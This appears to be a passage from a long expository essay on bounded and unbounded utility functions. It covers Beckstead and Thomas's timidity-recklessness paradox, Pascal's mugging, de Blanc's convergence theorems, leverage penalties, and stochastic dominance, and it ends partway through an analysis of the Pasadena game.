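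Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, explains the arbitrary-looking number by distinguishing an individual's utility function from a society's. She thinks an individual's utility levels off at a scale comparable to Dunbar's number, an estimate (roughly 150) of how many people one person can maintain relationships with. A society also acts as if it had a utility function, which results from bargaining among its members and levels off at around the current size of humanity. People who confuse the two find the current size of humanity a strangely arbitrary limit for their own values, so they conclude that there is no limit. They also have an incentive to confuse the two, because someone who seems to follow social norms unconditionally looks trustworthy. Kosoy gives no evidence about how people actually came to their views, and her explanation could be true of many people without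 being true of a particular person who claims to care about every life equally.

A limit could also come from variety. Larger universes can contain more kinds of lives, but Kosoy doubts that a choice of 10^100 books is noticeably better than a choice of 10^50. If only different lives add value, then once a universe contains every worthwhile kind of life, more lives might add nothing. Soares is unsure whether running a second identical copy of some happy people adds nothing or doubles the value. Christiano does not find it appealing to count only distinct experiences, so his preference doesn't depend on doing so.

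A limit on utility could also come from a person's attitude to risk. Extra lives might always be equally good, while the utilities used to evaluate gambles level off because the person is cautious about losing what they already have. Ordinary caution is not enough, because if utility is the logarithm of the number of lives, each further life adds less than the one before but total utility still grows without limit. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, but it doesn't supply a limit either. It values a chance of a prize at the prize's utility times a function of the probability, and this product grows without limit if the utility does.

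The height of the limit matters as much as its existence because, as Kosonen points out, a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. If we replace 10^11 in the formula by 10^1000, utility is still bounded and satisfies every axiom above, but a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^1000 lives is now worth far more than 10^13 lives for certain. Soares similarly complains that the debate over unbounded utility stands in for a debate over whether utility can be as large as 3^^^3. Christiano is less worried about very high finite limits. He thinks that if an enormous amount of value is possible, a good way to get it is probably to keep one's options open, work out what is going on and stay sane.

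### The devil's offers

A low limit on utility conflicts with the intuition that it is worth accepting a tiny extra risk for a vastly better prize. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to accommodate this intuition. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps making similar offers, each with ten times as many years and a probability 0.1 percent lower.

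| trades made | years of happy life | probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 14 | 10^14 | 0.986 |
| 15 | 10^15 | 0.985 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but a person who makes all of them swaps a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such prospects has at least one of three properties.

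- Timidity: however strictly one defines a slight decrease in probability, there is some prize and some slight decrease in its probability that no finite increase in the prize can make up for.
- Recklessness: for any finite prize and any positive probability, there is a finite prize so large that this probability of getting it is better than the first prize for certain.
- Non-transitivity: there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

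If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight decrease in its probability. A finite number of slight decreases will take a probability from 1 down to any positive number, so there is a chain of prospects, each better than the last, from a certain prize to a tiny chance of a huge one. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

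An expected utility maximiser is timid if the utility of finite prizes has an upper limit, and reckless if it has none. The formula u(N) shows why a limit leads to timidity. A sure 10^13 lives is worth 0.990, and no population is worth more than 1, so a 98 percent chance of a larger population, even 3^^^3 lives, is worth at most 0.98. The same happens with a smaller sacrifice of probability if the sure population is larger. For example, a sure 10^14 lives is better than a 99.9 percent chance of any larger number. If we apply the formula to years of life, the person on their deathbed accepts the devil's first fourteen trades, which raise their expected utility to 0.98511, and refuses the fifteenth, which would lower it to 0.98501.

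Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, had described a similar series of trades in a post called *The Lifespan Dilemma*. Someone has an 80 percent chance of living 10^(10^10) years. Omega, a very powerful being, offers to exchange this for a 79.99992 percent chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years, for a penny. Each such trade lowers the chance of survival by one part in a million, so after about 2.3 billion trades it is only 1 in 10^1000. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky trace the idea to an argument by Wei Dai and describe the result as a counterintuitive consequence of maximising expected utility when utility has no bound.

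Omega's prizes are harder to refuse than the devil's because they grow much faster. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their lifespan would stop trading with the devil after about a thousand deals, because by then another factor of ten adds too little utility. They would still take Omega's first offer, since it multiplies even the logarithm by a vast number. Only someone whose utility has an upper limit is sure to reach a point where no finite lifespan would tempt them.

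The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by arguing that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside, without being irrational, when it leads to paradox. This may be a reasonable attitude to the theorem, but the person with the ticket must still either stop trading or go on to the end.

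### What timidity and recklessness cost

Beckstead and Thomas construct cases in which timidity is harder to accept than refusing the devil's fifteenth trade, which may not seem so bad to someone who already expects 10^14 years. In one, a raffle has a 10 percent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 but has a 1 percent failure rate, and when it fails it saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. Each new version multiplies the usual number saved by ten and saves one fewer life in the unlikely case of failure, so it seems clearly better than the last. The thousandth version saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. A theory that is timid at these numbers implies that the original machine is at least as good as the thousandth version, so at least one of the thousand changes didn't make the machine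 better.

In another case, two options each depend on a coin toss. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is already close enough to the upper limit, the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years, and the first option is better.

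A lower limit on utility probably leads to worse conclusions. If N lives of misery have a utility of −N / (N + 10^11), then 10^13 miserable lives for certain are worth −0.990, while a 98 percent chance of any larger number, and otherwise none, is worth more than −0.98. Someone with these utilities would accept almost certain misery on any scale for a 2 percent chance of avoiding it. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower limits, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. But Savage's axioms require a lower limit as well as an upper one.

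Recklessness has its own problems, several of which do not depend on expected utility theory. A reckless person can construct a gamble like St Petersburg by choosing each prize so that a small chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. If a gamble that always turns out at least as well as another is at least as good, this gamble is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas think that a prospect better than every possible outcome of another should be better than that other prospect. This would make the gamble better than itself, which is impossible, so the reckless person must give up one of these two principles or transitivity.

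Reckless people also tend to become obsessed with infinite prizes. They would give up any finite number of happy years for a tiny chance of a much larger finite number. Living forever is better still, so they would also give up those years for the same tiny chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is rightly almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It can build an excellent finite utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members are obsessed with infinite prizes, they will probably keep searching, even as each failure makes success less likely.

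Beckstead and Thomas do not choose between timidity and recklessness. They are not inclined to give up transitivity either, though they think the problems with timidity and recklessness could fairly make someone more confident in giving it up.

### Whether distant lives affect local choices

Bounded utility makes the value of a local improvement depend on how much good there is elsewhere. Suppose someone has to choose between creating 10^13 lives for certain and a 98 percent chance of creating 10^15. If there are no other lives, the sure thing has the higher expected utility under u(N), 0.990 to 0.980. Now suppose they learn that distant galaxies, which they can never affect, contain 10^20 happy lives. Adding up to 10^15 lives to that total raises utility only slightly, but almost in proportion to the number added. The gamble adds 98 times as many lives on average, so it is now the better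 choice.

Uncertainty about distant places can have even stranger effects. In the example below, only one of the three columns will turn out to be true. The example has the same structure as cases in Beckstead and Thomas and in Kosonen.

| | probability 0.5 | probability 0.001 | probability 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives in a distant galaxy | 10^14 | 0 | 0 |
| lives created by option A | 10^20 | 0 | 0 |
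| lives created by option B | 0 | 10^14 | 0 |

Option A has 500 times the chance of creating a million times as many lives. If the galaxy were certainly empty, A would be worth about 0.5 and B about 0.001. Once we count the lives in the galaxy, B gives a 0.501 chance of 10^14 lives, which is worth 0.5005, while A is worth slightly less than 0.5. B is therefore better, even though neither option affects the galaxy. Kosonen makes the same point using the planet Kepler-186f, about 500 light-years away. Timidity is false if a higher probability of more lives is always better and uncertainty about what happens there is irrelevant to choices here.

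The past can have this effect as well. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report that life has always been good, though they cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the history is true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the history is true, the world's value is already near the upper limit, so the benefits to everyone add almost nothing. Under timidity, which is supposed to protect people from betting on long shots, the second policy could therefore be better even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

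Some forms of bounded utility avoid part of the problem. With the formula L / (S + 10^11), an extra life in a universe of known size has the same value however many other lives there are. News about distant galaxies would change a local choice only by changing the person's beliefs about the size of the universe. One could also count only what is in the region one can affect, but Beckstead and Thomas object that goods such as the best kinds of lives do not lose value because they are far away.

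People with unbounded utility can't entirely ignore distant places either. Kosonen gives an example in which someone flips a dime until it lands heads, on flip n. In the first arrangement, Earth and Kepler-186f each get 2^n happy lives. In the second, a penny flip decides which of them gets one life, and the other gets 2 × 2^n − 1. The first arrangement gives each place a St Petersburg gamble, with a half chance of 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. The second gives each place the same chances of 1, 3, 7 and so on, which is one life fewer in every case. Judging each place's prospects separately would therefore make the second arrangement worse overall, even though the total is 2 × 2^n lives in both, however the coins land.

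This weakens the objection to bounded utility but doesn't remove it. Kosonen notes that one can restrict the principle about distant places to cases where what happens there is statistically independent of what happens here. The restricted principle is consistent with preferring higher chances of better outcomes, and the two together still imply recklessness.

### Whether the utility function is up for grabs

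Many people who see these arguments agree that bounding utility would solve the problem but think it misdescribes what they want. Yudkowsky objects that the utility function is "not up for grabs". A theory of choice is supposed to help a person get what they value. If they value each additional life as much as the last, they should look for a theory that can handle that rather than change their values to suit the theory.

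The usual reply is that people don't observe their own utility functions. They observe some of their preferences, and a utility function summarises preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Someone who claims to have unbounded utility over all lotteries is making a claim about how they would choose in infinitely many cases, and Christiano's proofs show that this claim conflicts with other preferences they probably have. They may be wrong about what they want, as people sometimes are about ordinary values. For example, a person might say that killing is never acceptable, then add an exception when asked about self-defence. Their values may not have changed, because the first statement may have described them poorly.

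But this does not show which statement is the poor description. The person may be as sure that more lives are always proportionally better as they are of dominance, and the proofs show only that they cannot have both. Christiano compares someone who thinks that every universe has a bigger one that dwarfs it in importance to someone who strongly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He thinks there is about an even chance that no amount of philosophical progress would help such a person. One can also ask why consistent values that leave out something a person cares about should be better than inconsistent ones that include it. Consistency lets a person prove things about their choices, and a consistent ranking can put any world they are content with at the top. They risk accepting a bound because it is convenient and then persuading themselves that they wanted it all along.

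Even someone who finds bounded utility more plausible may not be sure of it. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on one popular approach to moral uncertainty, any doubt makes them reckless. Suppose that they and every moral theory they take seriously rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose also that they prefer A to B whenever every theory ranks A at least as high as B and some theory ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. For N lives, the sum might be 0.99 × N / (N + 10^11) + 0.01 × N / 10^11, where the second term comes from a theory that values every life equally. At 10^20 lives, the first term is about 0.99 and the second is ten million. The sum has no upper limit, however small the positive weight on the second term.

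Beckstead and Thomas think one could reasonably take this as an objection to using expected utility for uncertainty about morality. Gustafsson and Torpman, for example, defend the view that a person should follow whichever moral theory they find most likely. Someone who leans towards a bounded theory could then remain timid despite their doubts.

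## Keeping unbounded utility by limiting which beliefs are allowed

All of Christiano's proofs use lotteries whose prizes grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, commenting on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, therefore blames the beliefs rather than the utilities. He sees nothing wrong with unbounded utilities as long as extremely good and extremely bad events are also sufficiently unlikely. Someone who agrees can keep maximising expected utility but must never hold certain probability distributions.

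### Integrable utility

Garrabrant's condition is that utility must be integrable, meaning that its probability-weighted sum converges under the given probabilities. Suppose outcome n has utility 2^n, for every positive whole number n. The table compares probabilities proportional to 4^-n with the St Petersburg probabilities of 2^-n.

| outcome | utility | probability 3/4^n | product | probability 1/2^n | product |
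|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/16 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3/64 | 0.375 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 3/256 | 0.1875 | 1/16 | 1 |
| all | no limit | 1 | 3 | 1 | infinite |

The utilities are the same in both cases and have no upper limit, but the first lottery is worth 3 and the second has no finite value.

A person who starts with integrable beliefs will not arrive at the St Petersburg gamble by ordinary reasoning. Mixing two integrable lotteries gives another integrable lottery, whose value lies between theirs. Learning something that had a positive probability can raise a lottery's value a great deal but can't make it infinite. For example, if someone with the first lottery learns that the outcome is higher than 10, its value rises from 3 to 3,072. Evidence also can't turn the first set of probabilities into the second. Evidence changes the odds between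 two outcomes according to how likely it is under each. It would therefore have to be twice as likely under outcome 2 as under outcome 1, twice as likely again under outcome 3, and so on forever, which is impossible because no likelihood can exceed 1.

Mixing infinitely many integrable lotteries, however, can produce one that is not integrable. For example, getting outcome n for certain is an integrable lottery for every n, but mixing these lotteries with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives the St Petersburg gamble. Someone who accepts Garrabrant's condition must therefore leave out some infinite mixtures, including the lottery L that turned out to be better than itself. Dominance still holds for the mixtures that remain, because the value of each is the weighted average of the values of its parts.

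Garrabrant guessed, without checking, that preferences over such a restricted set could satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still require an unbounded utility function. He was right, because ranking the integrable lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, which mix only two lotteries at a time.

The mathematics is sound, but the condition makes what a person may believe depend on what they want. Take the earlier example, in which a population of two billion has probability 2/3 and each doubling is a third as likely as the last. Someone who values worlds in proportion to population can hold these beliefs, since the expected population is four billion. Someone who values them in proportion to the square of the population can't, because each doubling multiplies utility by four but divides probability by only three, so the terms in the expected utility sum keep growing.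 Both people could have the same evidence about the universe. If the first came to share the second's values, they would have to change their estimates of how many people exist without having learned anything about it.

### Finitely many outcomes at a time

The simplest way to guarantee convergence is to consider only finitely many outcomes at once. Several of Christiano's readers proposed this, and one suggested that a finite brain can't do anything else. Garrabrant explained that he had meant something more general, though some took him to be proposing the same thing. For example, the lottery worth 3 in the table satisfies his condition even though it has infinitely many outcomes.

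A finite list always has a finite expected utility, but the result can depend on where the list stops. Consider again the lottery with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose someone assigns a utility of 0 to every outcome they have not listed.

| outcomes listed | expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 |
| 4 | −0.8125 |
| 5 | 1.71875 |

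The person prefers the lottery to the baseline after listing an odd number of outcomes, and prefers the baseline after listing an even number. Their preferences are consistent at every moment, but listing one more outcome always reverses their choice.

Christiano can't see how to fit his own beliefs into a finite list, because he could name possible universes forever. The reader who had defended finite lists partly conceded the point. If each new universe matters more than the last, even after allowing for its lower probability, no finite list is a good approximation, so one has to assume that the product of probability and importance eventually shrinks. That is close to Garrabrant's condition. Strict finite lists also have trouble with surprises, because an outcome left off the list has a probability of zero, and ordinary updating can never raise a probability from zero.

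One could allow infinitely many possible decisions but require that each have only finitely many possible outcomes. Christiano answers with the example of parents deciding how to raise a child. Their choice affects how the child will behave in every decision the child might face. If there are infinitely many such decisions, the parents' choice has infinitely many possible outcomes, even if each of the child's decisions has only finitely many.

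### Combining infinitely many lotteries

Soares doubts that one can mix every infinite list of lotteries. This doubt is less restrictive than a rule about finite lists, because it still allows a lottery to have infinitely many outcomes. It also affects what a person can believe about a casino.

Suppose a casino offers the St Petersburg gamble. For any particular n, it is acceptable to believe that the casino would pay the prize for a first head on toss n, and the usual probabilities for the coin are acceptable too. Someone who believes all of this at once believes the gamble is real, so a person who rejects the combination must doubt either the coin or the casino. Doubting the casino is easier. If the chance that it can pay halves with each further toss, the products of probability and utility are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the game has an expected utility of 1.

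Soares reacts in roughly this way. If someone in Las Vegas offered him the gamble, he would expect them to run out of money too soon for it to be worth much. If they told him that the world really could keep the game going forever, he would be suspicious. He suggests that nobody may ever be physically able to keep doubling the amount of good in the region they can affect. He also wonders whether a long St Petersburg game is less likely than its short description suggests, because the player has to exist inside the world that runs it. He offers these ideas as guesses.

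This approach can handle the example of the parents. They can give each of the child's possible decisions a positive probability, provided that the probability falls fast enough as the stakes rise. It is less clear why anyone's honest beliefs should have this property. Christiano thinks his own uncertainty about the number of happy people in the universe does not have it. Soares said this shifted his view a little but did not persuade him.

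### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) also describes a general reason to expect probabilities to fall too slowly. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than 3^^^3. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but expected utility justifies ignoring the threat only if one assigns it a probability below about 1 in 3^^^^3.

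Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, is a common way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the probability for every extra bit in the program, regardless of how much time or memory the program needs. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky compares a mugger who offers to save 10^100 lives with one who offers to save 10^(10^100). The first offer is worth little if describing the mugger's world takes well over 332 bits, because 2^332 is about 10^100. For the second offer to be equally unattractive, the description would have to take around 10^100 bits, but a very short program can calculate 10^(10^100), so the larger number adds little to the description's length.

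People often reply that paying the mugger might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky doubts that they would cancel exactly. Someone who means the threat is at least slightly more likely to make it than someone who intends the opposite, and with this many lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability determines which choice has the higher expected utility.

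The problem remains even if one refuses to talk to strangers. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft on the same subject, describes a program that reproduces everything a person has observed so far and then runs a huge number of long, happy lives. Versions of the program differ only in a number m, which sets how many lives it runs. Each version needs a fixed number of bits, C, plus about log₂ m bits to specify m, so its probability is roughly (2^-C)/m. Suppose that it runs 2^m lives, far fewer than in the draft. Even if reproducing the person's observations makes C a million bits, the version with m = 1,000,100 adds more than 10^20 lives to the expected total. Versions with larger m add even more, so the expected total is infinite. All the versions fit the person's observations, so the evidence so far can't rule any of them out.

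### De Blanc's theorem

The draft's argument is about numbers of lives, but de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves a much more general result. It models an agent's environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number from the agent and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering an input k that it has not tried. The theorem has two conditions.

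- On the probabilities: every computable function that fits the known results has a positive probability. There is also a computable rule that takes any program for such a function and returns a positive number no higher than the function's probability.
- On the utilities: there is a computable function of the output that has no upper limit, and the size of the utility (ignoring its sign) is always at least as large.

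Under these conditions, the expected utility of trying any untried input k does not converge. Every unbounded computable utility function meets the second condition, and expected utility always converges when the utility function is bounded. So with such probabilities, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

1. Number all the programs, and let B(x) be the largest output on input k from any program numbered up to x, ignoring programs that never finish. B outgrows everything computable, in the sense that for any computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x. Otherwise, some computable function F would be greater than B everywhere. But one can write a program that finds its own number p and outputs F(p), so B(p) must be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
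2. Turn each program n into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces all the known results. For any other input, it searches for an output whose utility is guaranteed to be at least as large in size as program n's output on k, and returns the first one it finds.
3. These hypotheses can't be too improbable. The rule in the first condition gives a minimum probability for each, so there is a computable function q such that every usable hypothesis built from the programs up to x has probability at least 1/q(x).
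4. By the first step, B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. Each time this happens, take the program that produced B(x). The hypothesis built from it has a utility of at least B(x) in size and a probability of at least 1/q(x), so their product is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

A computer can work out how improbable a hypothesis might be from its description, but as descriptions get longer, the largest utilities they can produce grow faster than any function a computer can calculate. Garrabrant observed that the only computable functions that are integrable under Solomonoff-style probabilities are bounded, and he suspected that this is equivalent to the theorem. Another comment in the same discussion explains the idea with a short program that picks a target utility at random and then searches through outcomes until it finds one at least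 that good, which is already a St Petersburg game.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its observations. If that utility is computable and has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc says that making utility depend on observations is perhaps the most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that a person cares about their perception of their family and not about the family. The theorem doesn't cover someone who cares about the world itself, but the calculation about happy lives still applies to them.

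De Blanc lists other ways to keep expected utility finite. The utility function could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence of observations is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. This utility function is more a curiosity than something a person might want. One could also exclude some computable environments, or bound utility, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest approach.

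### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson, in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, suggested a different kind of restriction. Few people are in a position to decide the fate of many others, so the probability of being in such a position should fall as the number of others grows. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. In his version, at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event, and at most ten events can each largely determine how someone's life turns out. A randomly chosen person in a world of N people then has at most a 100 in N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of all N, or about 1 in N if we ignore the factor of 100.

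Suppose a mugger offers to save N lives for five dollars and then tears open the sky to demonstrate their powers. Suppose also that this sight is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if they are lying.

| lives offered | probability before | probability after | expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10^-20 | 10^-11 | 10^9 |
| 10^100 | 10^-100 | 10^-91 | 10^9 |
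| N, for any larger N | 1/N | 10^9/N | 10^9 |

The offer becomes more attractive as the evidence improves, but the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

The penalty is not enough by itself. Before the sky opens, the mugger's offer is worth one expected life for five dollars, which is still a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines someone haggling the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives. That offer is also worth one expected life, because the smaller number is 500 times as likely. Worse, if there is a 1 in N chance of saving N lives for every whole number N, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore also keeps the penalty for complexity. A story that takes 100 bits to describe then has a probability of about 2^-100/N, and the offer is worth only 2^-100 expected lives. The expected total converges because N cancels, leaving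 the complexity weights, which sum to at most 1.

The combined penalty avoids de Blanc's theorem by violating its first condition. To find a minimum probability for a hypothesis, one now has to know how many lives it puts at stake. The only general way to find this out is to run the program, which may never finish.

A penalty this strong can make a person unable to learn. Yudkowsky describes a physicist whose colleague has found simple equations that account for dark energy and fit all the data exactly. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create 10^(10^100) people. If people alive today can affect whether this happens, the physicist has to reject the equations however well they fit. A century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10^(10^26), which is far too small to overcome the penalty.

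Smaller stakes do not cause this difficulty. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, about 10^11 humans have lived so far, and what they do may determine whether the universe ever contains 10^80 centuries of life. The penalty assigns a prior probability of around 10^-68 to their having that much influence. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and a person gets more than 226 bits by looking around a room.

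Yudkowsky also noticed that someone who can't believe a huge claim may still act on it. In the table, the person pays the mugger after seeing the sky open, while still practically certain that the money will do no good. He found this odd. In their place, he would conclude that he had been wrong to give the story such a low probability. This departs from Bayesian updating, but he thought it reasonable for people who can't work out everything their beliefs imply. He called the whole proposal recent and weak, though he could see no better one.

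One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that we are even less free to choose our probabilities than our utilities, because probabilities are supposed to fit the world and we shouldn't change them to fix a problem with a sum. Hanson's argument partly answers this by giving a reason, based on facts about the world, to think that great influence is rare. But it works best if everyone who matters also makes decisions. If a world could contain vast numbers of beings who matter but never decide anything, most of its decision-makers might have enormous influence, so having such influence would not be improbable. Another reader asked about a mugger who threatens a single person with an enormous number of years of suffering. Counting people doesn't make this threat unlikely, so the probability penalty would have to be based on the number of moments of life or events instead.

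*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that muggers are lying or mistaken. It treats refusing to pay as obviously rational and argues that, given Beckstead and Thomas's results, dogmatism is the most promising way to justify the refusal. It concedes that such confidence does not entirely eliminate recklessness, because probabilities can fall as the stakes grow but too slowly to rule out every long shot.

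### Influence and the size of the universe

Christiano thinks a leverage penalty doesn't address his proofs, which are about the value of whole universes. It might be very unlikely that one person's decision affects 3^^^3 people, but a universe that could contain such a decision could also contain 3^^^3 people in ordinary situations. None of them needs unusual influence, so the penalty does not make their universe improbable, and the expected number of happy people can still be infinite. Their decisions may also be correlated. If 3^^^3 people reason in the same way about what to have for lunch, that decision has stakes as large as any a mugger could offer.

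Soares agreed. He was not enthusiastic about multiplying a hypothesis's probability by 1/3^^^3 by hand, and had meant "leverage penalty" to cover any reason why huge gambles might not distort careful reasoning. He had asked how anyone would learn that 3^^^3 happy people depended on them. Christiano replied that they could learn it the same way people come to think that 10^100 future lives might depend on the present. Soares accepted this and suggested not worrying about the larger number until one has comparable grounds for believing in it. As Christiano pointed out, under a strict leverage penalty, nobody could have such grounds.

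Christiano has a milder explanation of why a person needn't be obsessed with being pivotal. In a universe with 3^^^3 people, a comparable number will probably believe wrongly that everything depends on them. If they all make sacrifices because of this belief, their combined losses are about as large as the stakes of the one pivotal decision. People should therefore treat their own time as pivotal only if they have normal evidence that it is. Like Hanson's argument, this argument requires a connection between mattering morally and making decisions, but it does not require anyone to disbelieve in large universes. It also does not make the expected size of the universe finite.

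### Gambles that nobody could face

A reasonable person could imagine a St Petersburg gamble even if they could never believe they had been offered one. Christiano complained that people who exclude such gambles are saying they have no preferences about them, not just calling them unlikely. Soares didn't see why this followed, since he could think long games are much less likely than their simple descriptions would suggest and still consider them in thought experiments.

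Christiano offered an analogy in which someone intuitively judges that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and is troubled by this until they discover that B can never happen. He thinks they should still distrust their intuitions, because intuitions that reliably tracked what they wanted would have been consistent about impossible cases too. He would make an exception if the intuitions had somehow reflected the fact that B is impossible. But he is fairly sure that his own willingness to accept a 1 percent risk to double the size of the world doesn't reflect some deep fact about which beliefs a person could have. He counts the inconsistency as evidence against an intuition, but not as enough to dismiss it outright.

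Soares basically accepted this, agreeing that it is at least suspicious if a way of reasoning breaks down in a perfectly lawful scenario, even one that nobody will ever face. If utility is unbounded, he expects a better understanding to show that St Petersburg gambles are not lawful scenarios. He compares them with the request to imagine a physically identical copy of oneself that has no conscious experience. He thinks the right response to that request is to refuse and be able to explain why. He does not yet have such an explanation for St Petersburg gambles, and bounded utility remains fairly high on his list of possible answers.

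## Ranking gambles that have no expected value

One can also accept the St Petersburg gamble as an ordinary lottery and keep unbounded utility, but use another rule to rank lotteries whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. On this view, a lottery's value still depends only on the probabilities of its outcomes.

Zachary Goodsell defends such a view in *Unbounded Utility* (2023). He thinks people who exclude these gambles assume too much about the world. Richard Jeffrey had argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the expected value can be infinite even if the offer is probably a lie. If the casino has only a 1 in n chance of being able to pay the prize for toss n, the possible prizes add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to the expected value, and these still sum to infinity. He also compares the number of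 happy lives in the universe to the amount of gold in it, and finds it optimistic to conclude from decision theory that the expected amount of gold is finite.

Goodsell rejects bounded utility because of cases like the earlier coin toss, in which an extra second of misery outweighed a vast number of happy years. In his version, which he credits to Vann McGee, n happy lives are enough to bring utility very close to its limit. He finds it ridiculous that someone with bounded utility then has to prefer a half chance of giving a person an extra chocolate bar to a half chance of saving 99n lives in a world that already has n happy ones.

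### Stochastic dominance

One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets for the same coin toss. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though it is worse if the coin lands heads, because both tickets have a 1/2 chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

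Almost all decision theorists agree that one shouldn't choose a dominated option. If a lottery's value depends only on the probabilities of its payoffs, swapping payoffs between equally likely states doesn't change that value. Enough swaps will make the dominating lottery pay at least as much as the other in every state and more in some.

Stochastic dominance can rank gambles with infinite expected value. The table compares the St Petersburg gamble with a copy that pays 1 more whatever happens.

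| level of value | chance that St Petersburg reaches it | chance that the copy reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The copy is at least as likely as the original to reach any given payoff, and twice as likely to reach some payoffs, so it stochastically dominates the original. This is true even if the two gambles use different coins, in which case the original may well end up paying more. For the same reason, a St Petersburg gamble is better than a half chance of one, and a 99 percent chance of the gamble with a 1 percent chance of torture is better than a 1 percent chance of the gamble with a 99 percent chance of torture. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance therefore avoids the indifference between all infinitely good gambles that Christiano found so unappealing.

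### The Pasadena and Altadena games

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. As in the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, but if the first head comes on toss n, the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n, so gains alternate with losses. The Altadena game adds 1 to every payoff.

| first head on toss | probability | Pasadena payoff | probability × payoff | Altadena payoff |
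|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.67 | 1/3 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 6.4 | 1/5 | 7.4 |

Added in this order, the products for Pasadena are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which is the standard series for ln(1 + x) at x = 1. The total is therefore the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. But suppose we take one gain and then two losses each time:

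1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

= (1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + …

= 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

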